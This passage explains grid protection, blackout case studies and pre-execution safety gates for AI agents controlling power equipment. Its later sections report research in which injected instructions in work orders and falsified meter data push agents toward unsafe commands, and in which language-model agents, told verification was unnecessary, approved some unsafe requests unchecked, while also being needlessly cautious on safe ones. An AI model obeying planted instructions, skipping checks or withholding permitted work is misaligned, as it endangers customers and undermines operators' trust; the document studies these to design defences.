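| 1:51 a.m. | Frequency passes the generators' trip limit, which starts a nine-minute timer | Below 59.4 Hz |
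| 1:54 a.m. | Frequency reaches its lowest point; relays disconnect about 276 MW | 59.304 Hz |
| 1:55 a.m. | Operators raise the total to 8,500 MW; frequency climbs back past the limit | 59.401 Hz |
| 2:00 a.m. | Operators raise the total to 10,500 MW | Rising |
| 2:02 a.m. | Frequency returns to normal | Above 60 Hz |

If the grid's frequency had stayed below 59.4 Hz for nine minutes, relays protecting the generators would have disconnected about 17,000 MW of generation, and the whole grid might have collapsed. It stayed below that level for 4 minutes and 23 seconds.

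Operators could not rely on the automatic load-shedding scheme to save the grid, because its first step came at 59.3 Hz, below the generators' limit of 59.4 Hz. Frequency could stay between the two for nine minutes without triggering that step, and its lowest recorded point was just above 59.3 Hz. Only a few relays operated, because frequency came so close to their settings, and operators had to do the rest of the load shedding themselves.

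Their orders also took time to work. In the ten minutes before the large order at 1:55, operators called for another 4,000 MW of load shedding, but the connected load fell by only about 1,400 MW. It fell by about 6,600 MW more in the next 14 minutes. An extra five-minute review of the 1:50 order could therefore have used up most or all of the remaining margin, though this is a rough estimate because generators continued to fail and demand was also changing.

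People had time to act only because the generators failed one after another. Five of them stopped between 1:44 and 1:49, removing a total of 1,712 MW, less than 3 per cent of the load. A simultaneous loss of 17,000 MW would have been about 28 per cent. ERCOT's rotors held between 254 and 349 gigawatt-seconds of energy during the event. With those figures as *HS*, the formula gives an initial fall in frequency of 1.5 to 2 Hz per second. The real fall would have been faster because the energy stored in the lost generators' rotors would also have been lost. Once the nine minutes ran out, people would have had no time to act.

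The load shedding reached 20,000 MW that evening and continued for nearly three days. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died during the cold spell. Most of the deaths were connected to the power cuts, with causes such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. Fallen lines caused some of the outages, so the death toll can't be attributed to the operators' orders alone. A grid collapse would have exposed far more people to the same cold, and operators would have had to restart the grid from a total blackout while many power stations were frozen or short of gas. FERC and NERC found that the operators were right to order the shedding.

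Utilities normally carry out such orders by rotating outages, so that each group of customers loses power for only a short time. In Texas they also had to protect hospitals and other critical customers, and to keep at least 25 per cent of the load connected for the underfrequency relays to shed. If critical customers made up another 20 per cent, only 55 per cent of the load could be rotated. With 28 per cent off at any moment, each customer in the rotation would be without power about half the time. If the critical share were 40 per cent, it would be 80 per cent of the time. Utilities struggled to rotate the outages and had to cut some circuits that they normally reserved for the relays, which weakened the automatic defence.

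The shedding also reduced the fuel supply. Most of the gas production and processing sites that the inquiry surveyed were missing from the utilities' lists of critical customers. Some lost electricity and stopped sending gas, which left gas-fired power stations with less fuel and made more shedding necessary. FERC and NERC could not determine how much gas was lost this way, because the weather was cutting off power to gas sites at the same time. Nobody could have corrected those lists at 1:50 in the morning, so someone needed to check them months earlier.

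### Failing to act and acting needlessly

Protection engineers use separate terms for avoiding two kinds of error. *Dependability* is how reliably a device operates when it should, and *security* is how reliably it avoids operating when it shouldn't. The relay manufacturer SEL (2007) states that a design cannot maximize both. For example, a more sensitive relay misses fewer faults but trips more often when there is no fault.

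Engineers can improve the balance between missed faults and false trips by combining relays. Suppose each relay misses 1 per cent of real faults, trips on 1 per cent of the disturbances it should ignore, and errs independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Missed faults per 10,000 faults | False trips per 10,000 other disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| One relay | 100 | 100 |
| Two relays, either may trip | 1 | 199 |
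| Two relays, both must agree | 199 | 1 |
| Three relays, any two must agree | 3 | 3 |

If either of two relays can open the breaker, the pair misses a fault only when both fail, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01. But either one can cause a false trip. Requiring both to agree swaps the probabilities of a missed fault and a false trip. With two-out-of-three voting, either error occurs only if at least two relays are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 per cent. Voting greatly reduces both errors but requires a third relay.

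With a pre-execution check, a command reaches the equipment only if the controller issues it and the gate approves it. If each has a 1 per cent error rate, adding the gate cuts harmful commands from 100 in 10,000 to 1, but almost doubles the number of necessary commands that never arrive. This is usually worthwhile for routine switching. In an emergency, blocking a necessary command may be worse than allowing a harmful one, and the gate also adds delay.

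The independence assumption is optimistic. If a single cause, such as reversed wiring on a shared measuring transformer, causes all three relays to err once in 1,000 cases, two-out-of-three voting goes wrong about 13 times in 10,000 instead of 3. *Line Protection*, by Schweitzer, Whitehead and colleagues, therefore includes common-cause failures and hidden failures, which stay unnoticed until a relay has to act, in its comparison of redundant pairs with voting schemes. It also compares relays from one manufacturer with relays from several.

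Moving from "both must agree" to "either may trip" prevents 198 missed faults per 10,000 faults and adds 198 false trips per 10,000 other disturbances. "Either may trip" is the better choice if the number of real faults multiplied by the harm from missing one is larger than the number of other disturbances multiplied by the harm from a false trip. Engineers have traditionally favoured dependability, because the N-1 rule means a healthy grid can lose a line without harm, while an uncleared fault can destroy equipment.

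On a heavily loaded grid, a false trip may start or spread a cascade. For dependability, many of the relays that acted in August 2003 also covered faults well beyond their own line, in case another relay failed to clear one. That afternoon, these relays registered heavy current and low voltage as a distant fault and disconnected lines that had no fault. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that this made the cascade faster and wider, and left less time in which operators might have contained it.

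One response is to change the voting rule with the state of the grid. *Implementation of a Security-Dependability Adaptive Voting Scheme* (Quint, Badayos and Mazur, 2012) describes a design in which relays trip normally while the grid is safe but have to vote before tripping when it is under stress. The system judges the state of the grid before a fault occurs, so the judgement doesn't delay clearing the fault. But it introduces a new way to fail, since a wrong judgement selects the wrong rule.

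### Moving the check earlier

When there is no time to check an action just before it happens, people have to check it in advance, as engineers do for any protective relay. For underfrequency relays, NERC's mandatory standard *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding* requires planners to design for a shortage of up to 25 per cent of the load and to simulate the design at least every five years. The simulation must include the trip settings of certain generators, because a generator that disconnects too early counteracts the load shedding. Where the plan calls for it, equipment must also switch automatically to prevent high voltage after load shedding.

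Such a study tests only what its criteria cover. The standard's frequency test ends after 60 seconds, or sooner if frequency settles between 59.3 and 60.7 Hz. That test alone would accept a frequency that settled at 59.35 Hz, which in Texas would have started the nine-minute timer. The 17,000 MW at risk there also exceeded the 25 per cent shortage that the standard covers.

When an emergency lasts minutes, people can agree in advance on when to act. ERCOT's rules tied each stage of its emergency plan to the amount of reserves that could respond quickly to a fall in frequency. Below 2,300 MW, operators called on customers who had contracted to reduce their demand. Below 1,430 MW, operators could order load shedding. Reserves fell to 1,377 MW at 1:18 a.m., and operators ordered the first shedding two minutes later. They had to decide how much load to disconnect, but they didn't have to debate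 whether the situation justified it.

FirstEnergy also had a written plan, updated every year, but its operators had no simulator training and had never experienced a major disturbance. After a blackout in 1965, much of the neighbouring north-east adopted a rule requiring utilities to be able to shed load manually within ten minutes. Provided someone gave the order, load shedding at that speed would have fitted within the 20 minutes between the Ohio supervisor's warning and the loss of Sammis–Star.

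A *remedial action scheme* prepares a more specific response. Suppose two lines carry power from a group of wind farms, and each can carry 1,000 MW. When the wind farms produce 1,300 MW, losing one line would overload the other by 300 MW. The scheme detects the loss and immediately disconnects 300 MW of wind power. Operators arm it only when output exceeds 1,000 MW, so on a calm day a false signal disconnects nothing. They can take several minutes to decide whether to arm it, because neither line has failed yet. But if they forget to arm it, the scheme won't act when a line fails.

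An armed scheme acts without anyone reviewing each command, so the review has to cover the scheme itself. NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023) sets out the requirements, in a version FERC approved in *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (2017).

| When | What the standard requires |
|---|---|
| Before a scheme enters service, changes its function or retires | The owner submits the details; the reliability coordinator, which oversees the wider grid, reviews them, normally within four months; the owner must resolve every reliability issue to get approval |
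| At least every five years | A planner evaluates whether the scheme still solves its problem and whether it interferes with other schemes |
| At least every six years, or twelve for schemes that can't endanger the wider grid | The owner tests that the scheme works |
| Normally within 120 days of an operation, or a failure to operate | The owner helps to analyse whether the right conditions triggered it, whether it worked as designed and whether it had side effects |
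| Within six months of finding or learning of a deficiency | The owner submits a plan to correct it |

The five-yearly evaluation covers both kinds of error. To be secure, a scheme that could endanger the wider grid must not cause instability, a cascade or an overload if a single faulty component triggers it by mistake. To be dependable, it must still let the grid meet its performance requirements if a single component fails when the scheme is needed. In the wind-farm example, the planner would have to simulate both an unnecessary loss of 300 MW and the loss of a line while part of the scheme is broken.

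A grid that is adding data centres and solar plants can change considerably in five years, so a scheme that passed its last evaluation may not suit the present network. NERC requires a new review when an owner changes what a scheme does, but gradual changes in the surrounding grid may not be reviewed until the next evaluation. An operator can partly compensate by comparing current conditions with those in the study each time the scheme is armed.

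Some emergencies also develop in ways that no prepared scheme can handle. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force used simulations to test whether automatic schemes could have detected the approaching cascade in 2003 and contained it by splitting the grid at chosen points. It concluded that they would have been ineffective that day. Undervoltage relays around Cleveland and Akron would have had a better chance, because they could have shed the 1,500 MW before Sammis–Star failed.

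## What can a check before execution establish?

A gate can withhold a harmful command only if one of its checks tests for that kind of harm. Suppose a town draws all of its 140 MW over two identical parallel lines, A and B. Each line is carrying 70 MW and can carry up to 100 MW. An operator wants to open line A for repairs. Opening it immediately would leave line B carrying 140 MW. The operator could instead start the town's own power station first to cut the transfer over the lines to 95 MW, and then open line A.

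| Check | Open line A at 140 MW | Open line A at 95 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Valid format and permission | Pass | Pass |
| Interlocks | Pass | Pass |
| Select-before-operate | Pass | Pass |
| Synchronism | Applies only to closing | Applies only to closing |
| Predicted next state | Fail: line B would carry 140 MW | Pass: line B would carry 95 MW |
| N-1 security | Fail: line B would already be overloaded | Fail: losing line B would cut the town off from the grid |
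| Recoverability | Depends on whether anyone can relieve line B before it trips | Depends on the fallback for losing line B |

### The command and the switches around it

The simplest check covers the command's format. Software confirms that the breaker exists, that "open" is a valid command for it, and that any number is within range. It would reject an order for 5,000 MW from a 300 MW generator, for example. A permission check then confirms that the sender has authority over the breaker and, for some commands, that a person has approved them.

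Permission rules can be very reliable if they run outside the language model. In *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026) tested an AI agent on a simulated transmission grid while a separate software layer enforced four safety rules. The rules held in all 1,416 runs across four language models and added 12 to 16 milliseconds. Without the layer, the same model carried out every action that required approval without getting it. But an operator with full authority can still overload line B with a correctly formed command.

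An *interlock* blocks a command that would be dangerous given the positions of nearby switches. A disconnector, a switch that isolates equipment for maintenance, can't safely interrupt a large current, so an interlock stops it from opening until the breaker beside it is open. Another interlock may stop anyone from energising a line that a crew has connected to earth. These rules are quick to test because they depend on only a few switch positions, but they don't take the load on line B into account.

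Many substations also use *select-before-operate*, which splits each operation into two messages. *As-Build Equipment Installation/Commissioning*, a procedure for bringing breakers into service, describes how the operator selects a breaker, receives confirmation, and only then sends the command to open or close it. The selection can also lock out other users for a set time. This makes it less likely that an operator will open the wrong breaker or that two people will operate the same one at once, but it doesn't test how the operation will affect the network.

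Manufacturers add other checks to the two steps. A relay manual on ManualsHive lists command authority, mutual exclusion and interlocking as separate tasks, and a manual on ManualsLib describes interlocking and synchronism tests before each step. The sender of a command may be able to influence some of these checks. Inductive Automation's *system.iec61850.select*, which documents a function for controlling substation devices, warns that a setting called "Check" can affect how the device applies its interlocks and synchronism test. A gate for an AI agent should therefore control this setting itself, because the agent might otherwise be able to weaken the checks.

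An approval can also go out of date before industrial equipment moves. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) addresses this problem.

### Closing a breaker safely

A *synchronism check* compares the voltage, frequency and angle on the two sides of an open breaker before it closes. *New Developments in Generator Synchronizing Systems* (Thompson and Gubba Ravikumar, 2011) lists three industry limits for generators: an angle difference of at most 10 degrees, a voltage difference between 0 and +5 per cent, and a frequency difference of at most 0.067 Hz in either direction.

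At the largest permitted frequency difference, the angle changes by about 24 degrees per second (0.067 × 360), so it crosses the whole range from −10 to +10 degrees in about 0.83 seconds. The breaker's contacts take time to close, so the operator or automatic device must send the command slightly early. Thompson and Gubba Ravikumar tested two computer displays that lagged by 12 and 15 degrees at this speed, which is more than the permitted 10 degrees. Those displays were meant for monitoring an automatic device, where the lag does no harm, but a person relying on them to close the breaker by hand would have closed it too late.

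Typical systems require at least two devices to agree before the breaker closes. The second device should receive its voltage signals by a separate route, because a single wrongly wired measuring transformer, like the one at BC Hydro, could otherwise give both devices false readings. If the measurements are correct, passing the check establishes that closing the breaker won't cause the out-of-phase damage described earlier, but not that the network can carry the power that flows afterwards.

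A synchronism check can also prevent operators from reversing an earlier disconnection. On 8 September 2011 a 500-kilovolt line from Arizona towards California tripped, and the cascade that followed cut off about 2.7 million customers in the United States and Mexico. The line was undamaged, and its owner, Arizona Public Service, told the regional coordinator that it could reclose the line quickly. But with the line open, power had moved to other routes, which increased the phase angle between the line's two ends. FERC and NERC (2012) calculated an angle of 72 degrees, while the line's synchronism relay allowed reclosing only at 60 or less.

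The company had no way to measure the angle while the line was dead. Operators would have had to change the output of about 1,800 MW of generation near the line's two ends to bring the angle within the limit, and FERC and NERC doubted that the operators could have done this quickly.

### Predicting the next state and the next failure

Software can predict the effect of opening line A by using a *network twin*, a computer model of the network. It starts from the state estimate, opens line A in the model, calculates the new flows and compares them with the equipment's ratings. The model would show 140 MW on a line that can carry 100 MW, so the gate would reject the command. After the operator cuts the transfer to 95 MW, the same command passes with 5 MW to spare.

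The N-1 test repeats this calculation for the loss of each major component in turn. In the example, the grid fails the test even before anyone opens line A, because losing either line would put 140 MW on the other. Reducing the transfer to 95 MW makes the grid secure while both lines are in service. Opening line A is then within equipment limits, but it leaves the town with only line B, and losing that line would cut the town off from the grid.

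Whether this breaks the rule depends on the rule's exact wording. The *Final Report* by UCTE, then the association of transmission operators in continental Europe, defines the rule to mean that a single failure must not start a cascade or cause a significant loss of load. An operator may accept some loss of supply in its own area if the loss is predictable, locally limited and compatible with secure operation. It might accept the risk to one town for an afternoon of repairs, but that decision is about the customers, and the flow calculation can't settle it.

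The report covers a disturbance on 4 November 2006, when the German operator E.ON Netz opened a double-circuit line over the river Ems so that a new cruise ship could pass. A calculation at 21:29 had shown no limit violations. Staff assumed from experience, without calculating, that the grid would also be N-1 secure once the line was open. They opened the two circuits at 21:38 and 21:39, and for half an hour nothing failed. Then the load on the Landesbergen-Wehrendorf line rose past the warning level set by the neighbouring operator, RWE.

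E.ON Netz responded by joining two busbars, the conductors that a substation's lines connect to. Staff expected this to reduce the current on the overloaded line by about 80 amperes, but again they didn't calculate it. Later simulations showed that the current rose by 67 amperes. The line tripped two seconds after the switching, and about 15 seconds later the European grid had split into three parts. The western part lost 8,940 MW of imports and had to shed about 17,000 MW of load. UCTE's interim report (2006) lists the missing numerical N-1 analysis among the root causes.

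A check also needs the right limits to compare its prediction against. The relay at E.ON Netz's end of the Landesbergen line was set to trip at 3,000 amperes, but RWE's relay at the other end was set to trip at 2,100. The dispatchers didn't account for the lower setting. A check that used only the higher one could have predicted the current perfectly and still allowed the switching.

An operator may also get a correct warning but plan to deal with the overload only if it happens. In 2011, 44 minutes before the Arizona line tripped, software at the Imperial Irrigation District, a Californian utility, showed that losing one of its two Coachella Valley transformers would overload the other, according to FERC's *Sequence of Events* (2012). FERC and NERC found that one of the affected operators was relying on plans to correct such overloads after the first failure. But the relays on the Coachella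 Valley transformers would trip at 127 per cent of the normal rating, just above the emergency rating of 110 per cent, which left people too little time to act. Raising generation beforehand might have prevented the cascade.

### Testing whether a fallback still works

A *recoverability check* tests whether a fallback can still return the system to safe limits after the command. In the two-line example, losing line B after line A has opened removes 95 MW of the town's 140 MW supply, or 68 per cent. Underfrequency relays that can disconnect 25 to 30 per cent of the load wouldn't keep the local power station running. A remedial action scheme might, if it disconnected 95 MW of load as soon as line B tripped and left the station supplying the other 45 MW. The operator might also be able to close line A again, but not after a repair crew has taken down its conductors.

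The check should approve the switching only if at least one tested fallback is ready. For the remedial action scheme, engineers would need evidence that the station can run separately from the main grid and supply 45 MW. Even then the command would fail a strict N-1 test, because losing line B would still cut off most of the town. N-1 security is meant to prevent such an interruption, while recoverability limits how long it lasts.

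The *Simplex architecture* is one of several ways control engineers have automated such a check. It combines an advanced controller, which may be too complex to verify, with a simpler baseline controller that engineers have verified. A decision module examines each action the advanced controller proposes and switches to the baseline controller if necessary. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *admissible* if it satisfies every safety limit, and *recoverable* if the baseline controller can keep the system within those limits from that state onward.

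Suppose a water tank overflows at 10 metres, and its level can rise by 0.5 metres a minute. The baseline controller can close the inlet valve, but this takes four minutes, during which the level may rise by 2 metres. Any level below 10 metres is admissible, but only levels below 8 metres are recoverable. If the decision module checks once a minute, it must hand over to the baseline controller by 7.5 metres, because the level could rise another 0.5 metres before the next check. A check that looked only one minute ahead would allow filling to continue at 9 metres, even though the tank could then overflow if the controller began closing the valve immediately.

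The guarantee fails if the fallback doesn't work, for example because a valve sticks. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) states that a Simplex system is guaranteed to stay safe only if the safety controller and the decision module both execute correctly. Some designers therefore put most of their verification effort into the fallback. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from hitting the ground by taking over and performing a fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull-up. Other designers don't verify the backup controller in advance, and instead have the system calculate safe paths as it runs and keep the most recent one ready.

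Designers must also choose how to calculate the boundary of the recoverable states. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) explains that formulas prepared in advance take very little computing time but can be overly cautious. Some systems instead test a whole sequence of commands at runtime, and use a stored safe sequence if the test doesn't finish in time.

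A *safety shield* applies similar logic to a system that learns by trial and error. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes software that builds a shield from formal safety rules and a simplified model of the environment. The shield corrects actions that would break the rules, and it doesn't depend on how the learning system works internally. In the paper's experiments, agents with shields performed at least as well as those without. The main drawback is that someone has to supply at least an approximate model of when each action is unsafe.

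A *predictive safety filter* looks for a complete backup plan each time the controller proposes an action. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) expresses this as an optimisation problem. In simplified form, the filter chooses actions *u*₀, *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ₋₁ so as to:

- keep *u*₀ as close as possible to the proposed action;
- keep every predicted state *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ and every action within its limits;
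- finish with *x*ₙ in a *terminal set*, a group of states that a known controller can keep safe indefinitely.

The filter carries out only *u*₀ and then solves the problem again from the new state. If a backup plan exists after the proposed action, the filter passes the action unchanged; otherwise it alters the action as little as possible. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) notes that the terminal set can be small and simple, because planning extends safety to all states from which the system can reach that set. If the filter finds no new plan at the next step, it continues with the previous one, as *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) also proposes.

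The filter could slightly change a command that sets a generator's output, for example by reducing it from 80 to 74 MW. A breaker can only be open or closed, so the filter would have to approve the command, refuse it or wait.

The backup plan depends on the accuracy of the model used to compute it. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that small deviations from the model can make a predictive safety filter fail, for example by leaving the system in a state for which no plan meets every limit. They add a second calculation that steers the system back within its limits, and it always has a solution because it allows limits to be exceeded at a penalty. This would suit a transformer that can tolerate a brief overload, but it wouldn't help once a generator breaker has closed out of phase.

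Gates for office work can sometimes use a simpler test. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a controller that checks whether anyone could reverse or compensate for an insurance payment before it is made. A company can answer this in advance for most payments, but the answer for a circuit breaker changes with grid conditions.

### TwinGridShield: a gate based on the predicted state

Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, applies a next-state check to commands from AI agents. The agent can't operate equipment directly. It can propose only four kinds of action: changing a generator's output, opening a line or transformer, shedding load, or doing nothing. For the estimated state *x* and proposed action *a*, the release rule is:

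*G*(*x*, *a*) = 1[*a* has a valid format] × 1[*f̂*(*x*, *a*) is in *S*]

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise, so the gate releases a command only when both conditions are true. *f̂* is the network twin's prediction of the next state. The safe set *S* contains the states in which the network is connected, every line and generator is within its limits, and load shedding stays below fixed maximums, with a separate maximum for critical customers. If *G* is 0, the gate does nothing to the equipment, lists the limits that the command would break, and refers the case to a person or a separately certified controller.

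Rafy proves that no released command leads outside *S* under three assumptions: every command passes through the gate, the equipment executes only released commands, and the twin predicts the relevant quantities exactly. The proof is short because the rule already requires the predicted state to be in *S*. Engineers can enforce the first two assumptions through access controls, but no real model satisfies the third.

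The test used the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard small network with 14 connection points, five generators and 20 lines and transformers. This network has no suitable ratings, so Rafy set each rating at 135 per cent of the normal flow or 25 MW, whichever was higher. Loads varied across the 1,000 trials, half of which represented attacks in which someone plants misleading instructions in a document the agent reads, such as a work order.

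Rafy generated the proposals with a random program and used no language model. The program was set to choose an unsafe action 84 per cent of the time under attack and 6 per cent of the time otherwise. The same proposals then went through four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Unsafe releases in 500 attacked trials | Unsafe releases in all 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 421 | 461 |
| Check of the command's format | 421 | 461 |
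| Filter for suspicious text | 210 | 250 |
| TwinGridShield | 0 | 0 |

The format check stopped nothing because every unsafe proposal was a valid command. The text filter caught attacks with obvious wording but missed disguised instructions and false procedures. TwinGridShield took a median of 0.18 milliseconds per command and blocked no safe ones.

The 421 unsafe releases reflect the program's 84 per cent setting, so they don't measure how often an attacker can mislead a real agent. The zero is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Rafy used the same network model, state, ratings and limits to decide which actions were unsafe as the gate used to block them. Any unsafe release would have meant the software wasn't applying its own rule. As Rafy acknowledges, the result shows that the program works as written.

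In a second, more informative experiment, the gate kept its original model while the simulated grid had different loads or lower ratings. The table shows the rate of *unsafe approvals*, the share of harmful commands that the gate let through.

| Size of the error | Random error in each load | All ratings overstated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5 per cent | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10 per cent | 4.02% | 16.85% |
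| 20 per cent | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Load errors did less damage because some loads were higher than the gate assumed and others lower, so their effects on a line partly cancelled out. Every overstated rating, by contrast, makes the gate allow too much load on a line. If line B's real capacity were 80 MW and the model still had 100 MW, the gate would approve opening line A even if that left line B carrying 95 MW.

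The worst result in the table corresponds to a catch rate of about 70 per cent for wrong commands in the break-even formula. With the other figures from the first break-even example, this raises the break-even loss from about $221,000 to $284,000, so an imperfect gate may still be worth having. However, the formula treats errors as separate events, whereas a wrong line rating will mislead the gate every time a command affects that line. A safety margin on ratings would reduce unsafe approvals but block more harmless commands. The experiment also did not cover deliberate corruption of the evidence that an agent and its gate share, which *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) identifies as a gap in this research.

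The gate also makes no N-1 test, so it would approve the switching at 95 MW even if the ratings were correct. Repeating the calculation for the loss of each of the 20 lines and transformers would take only about 4 milliseconds at the median rate, so speed doesn't explain the omission. It would take longer on a real network, which is far larger. The twin also uses DC power flow, a simplified calculation that leaves out voltage and reactive power, so it couldn't have predicted the rise in voltage that brought down the Iberian grid. The study doesn't model cascades or sequences of commands either.

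In an emergency, the release rule may block a command that would help. Suppose line A has already failed and line B is carrying 140 MW. Shedding 20 MW would reduce the overload, but line B would still carry 120 MW, so the predicted state would be outside *S* and the gate would block the command. The gate would release a single order to shed 40 MW, unless that exceeded the maximum for load shedding. Operators in Texas shed load in steps, and a gate for such emergencies would need a rule that permits commands that only reduce an overload.

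### Grid-Agent: trial and rollback in a simulation

*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model plans how to correct overloads, abnormal voltages and disconnected areas in a power grid. The planner can operate switches, add batteries and use their power, or reduce customers' consumption. Software applies the plan to a copy of the network model, and a validator then calculates whether the problems have gone and whether new ones have appeared. The system allows partial improvement, but if the plan hasn't improved matters, it restores the earlier copy and the planner tries again.

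Zhang, Saber and colleagues tested six language models on three standard networks with up to 69 connection points. Four models solved every scenario, while the two smallest solved 63 and 44 per cent. The fastest averaged under six seconds. The researchers describe the work as an exploration, not a finished product. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), whose standard is an explicit gate that fails safely, rates the system's verification as partial.

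A plan can reach a good final state through an unsafe intermediate step. If an operator opens line A before cutting the transfer to 95 MW, the network ends in the same state as with the opposite order, but line B carries 140 MW in between. Grid-Agent recalculates the network after each action, but the published procedure uses the result only to check whether all the problems are gone, so it doesn't reject a plan for overloading a line at an intermediate step. A gate for real equipment would have to check each step in order.

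Grid-Agent rolls back a plan by restoring a saved copy of its network model. If a plan disconnects 10 MW of customers and doesn't help, restoring the copy brings back exactly 10 MW, because no time has passed in the model and no houses have cooled. On a real feeder, cold load pickup could raise the demand well above 10 MW. Grid-Agent can also remove a battery from the model with one instruction, but a crew would have to remove a real one. To find out whether a field action can be undone, engineers would have to simulate the reverse steps from the conditions the action leaves, including the higher demand, the angle across the open breaker and the time people need to do the work.

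## Why do checks approve harmful actions?

A gate can work as designed and still release a harmful command, as TwinGridShield did when its line ratings were too high. A gate can also release a harmful command because an attacker falsified the measurements, conditions changed after the approval, the checking software has a bug, or the harm builds up over several commands that each look safe.

### When the agent and the gate use the same wrong data

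A check that reads the same data as the agent will usually approve the agent's action, whether the data are right or wrong. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Qianxue Xia of the University of Arkansas tested how reliable this approval is, using a simulated local grid with 123 connection points and 26 solar installations.

Solar installations raise the voltage around them when they export power, so the operator limits their exports. In the simulation, an agent requests a looser limit for a few installations. The gate adds the rise predicted by its network model to the present voltage, and approves the request if the total is no more than 5 per cent above normal. Suppose the state estimate gives a voltage of 103.0 per cent of normal and the model predicts a rise of 1.8 points. The total is 104.8 per cent, so the gate approves. But if the true voltage is 103.4 per cent, the change will push it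 to 105.2 per cent, which is over the limit.

Xia kept a hidden "true" grid separate from the operator's picture of it and generated 1,654 requests whose outcomes lay close to the limit. The conventional gate combined a network model with standard statistical tests for bad measurements. With accurate data, it approved 3 per cent of the unsafe requests and rejected 3 per cent of the safe ones. Xia then falsified the readings from the solar installations. The statistical tests rarely detected the false readings, and the gate approved 95 per cent of the unsafe requests.

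| Gate | Unsafe requests approved, falsified data | Safe requests rejected, accurate data |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 95% | 3% |
| Conventional, with a 0.5 per cent safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| Conventional, with a 1 per cent safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Asks the falsified source for new readings | 94% | 3% |
| Compares the estimate with independent meters | 58% | 4% |
| Recalculates the outcome from independent meters | 3.2% | 21% |
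| Recalculates, then tries out part of the change | 3.1% | 22% |

A safety margin was a poor defence. Even when the margin was so wide that the gate rejected every safe request, it still approved 22 per cent of unsafe ones. Readings from customers' electricity meters, which the attacker did not control, worked much better, but only if they could override the estimate. In the example above, a meter shows 103.4 per cent where the estimate shows 103.0. A gate that only compares the two may treat the difference as ordinary meter error and approve the request, whereas one that adds the predicted rise to the meter reading gets 105.2 per cent and rejects it.

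Xia also tried feeding the meter readings into the state estimate. When each gate was tuned to reject about 10 per cent of safe requests, this version approved 32 per cent of unsafe ones, compared with 8 per cent for the gate that recalculated the outcome. The four meter readings carried too little weight against the falsified data and typically corrected only about a sixth of the error.

If a gate blocked 22 per cent of right commands, the share of safe requests rejected in Xia's test, and caught 97 per cent of wrong ones, the break-even loss in the earlier section's first example would rise from about $221,000 to about $1.2 million. However, every safe request in that test lay within 1 per cent of the voltage limit. Without the trial step, the gate rejected 56 per cent of the safe requests within 0.25 per cent of the limit, but only 1 per cent of those at least 0.75 per cent away. An operator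 could therefore reserve this check for close cases. Fetching the meter readings it needs also takes minutes.

The new gate performed worse when the operator's records were wrong. Local grids carry power on three conductors, called phases, and records sometimes assign a solar installation to the wrong one. With this error, the conventional gate approved 42 per cent of unsafe requests and the new gate 12 per cent. The meters could not fully correct the error because the operator used the same records to identify each meter's phase. Making part of the change first helped more, because the gate could then compare the actual rise in voltage with the predicted one. When the records understated a line's impedance, unsafe approvals fell only from 24 to 10 per cent.

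Xia then designed falsified data to defeat each gate. The falsified data got 87 per cent of unsafe requests through the first version of the new gate, because its prediction of the voltage rise still depended partly on data that an attacker could falsify. After Xia based the prediction on the operator's own settings, the figure fell to 20 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for the gate that fed meter readings into the estimate. Few of the approved requests were far over the limit. Of the requests that would have exceeded it by more than 0.5 per cent, 1.7 per cent got through. A different attack might do better, since Xia searched only a fixed set of methods.

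### What AI agents did with an independent check

In November 2026 Xia used three language models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, as the agent. They could consult the estimate, the network model and the independent meters, and try out part of a change. They usually checked the falsified estimate, although Xia had expected them to accept it, as the conventional gate had. Without any gate, they read the independent meters in 89 to 100 per cent of episodes and caused no violations in 174 unsafe requests with falsified data.

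A short note in the request saying that verification was not required weakened this habit. Haiku then approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters in the wrong places, and Opus approved none. When Xia applied the new gate to the agents' decisions, it blocked all three approvals. Across the runs with falsified data or phase errors, the gate removed seven violations and added none.

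The agents were also more cautious than necessary. For safe requests with accurate data, they allowed only 68 to 76 per cent of the extra export, mostly because they approved some requests only in part. A simple program that relied on the estimate, combined with the new gate, allowed 96 per cent.

In another experiment, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the gate as a tool. In one arrangement they could choose whether to use it, and in the other the simulated grid accepted only changes the gate had approved. Xia also tested a program that never used the tool.

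| Proposer | Use of the gate when voluntary | Violations when voluntary | Violations when compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 93% of episodes | 10 of 164 unsafe requests | 12 of 164 |
| Sonnet | 100% | 11 of 164 | 14 of 164 |
| Program that never used the gate | 0% | 72 of 164 | 0 of 164 |

Making the check compulsory did not reduce the agents' violations, and the small increases could easily be due to chance. The gate had approved all but one of the harmful changes. Most of the violations involved phase errors, which the gate often missed. In the one case it had not approved, the gate's own trial of part of a change pushed the voltage just over the limit. The rule did stop the program that never used the gate, but it also blocked every safe change that program proposed.

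Requiring the check therefore protects against agents that would skip it, but only a better check can reduce the remaining errors. Xia tested one family of models on one small grid, with attacks that did not adapt to what the agents checked, so we don't know how often other agents would skip the check.

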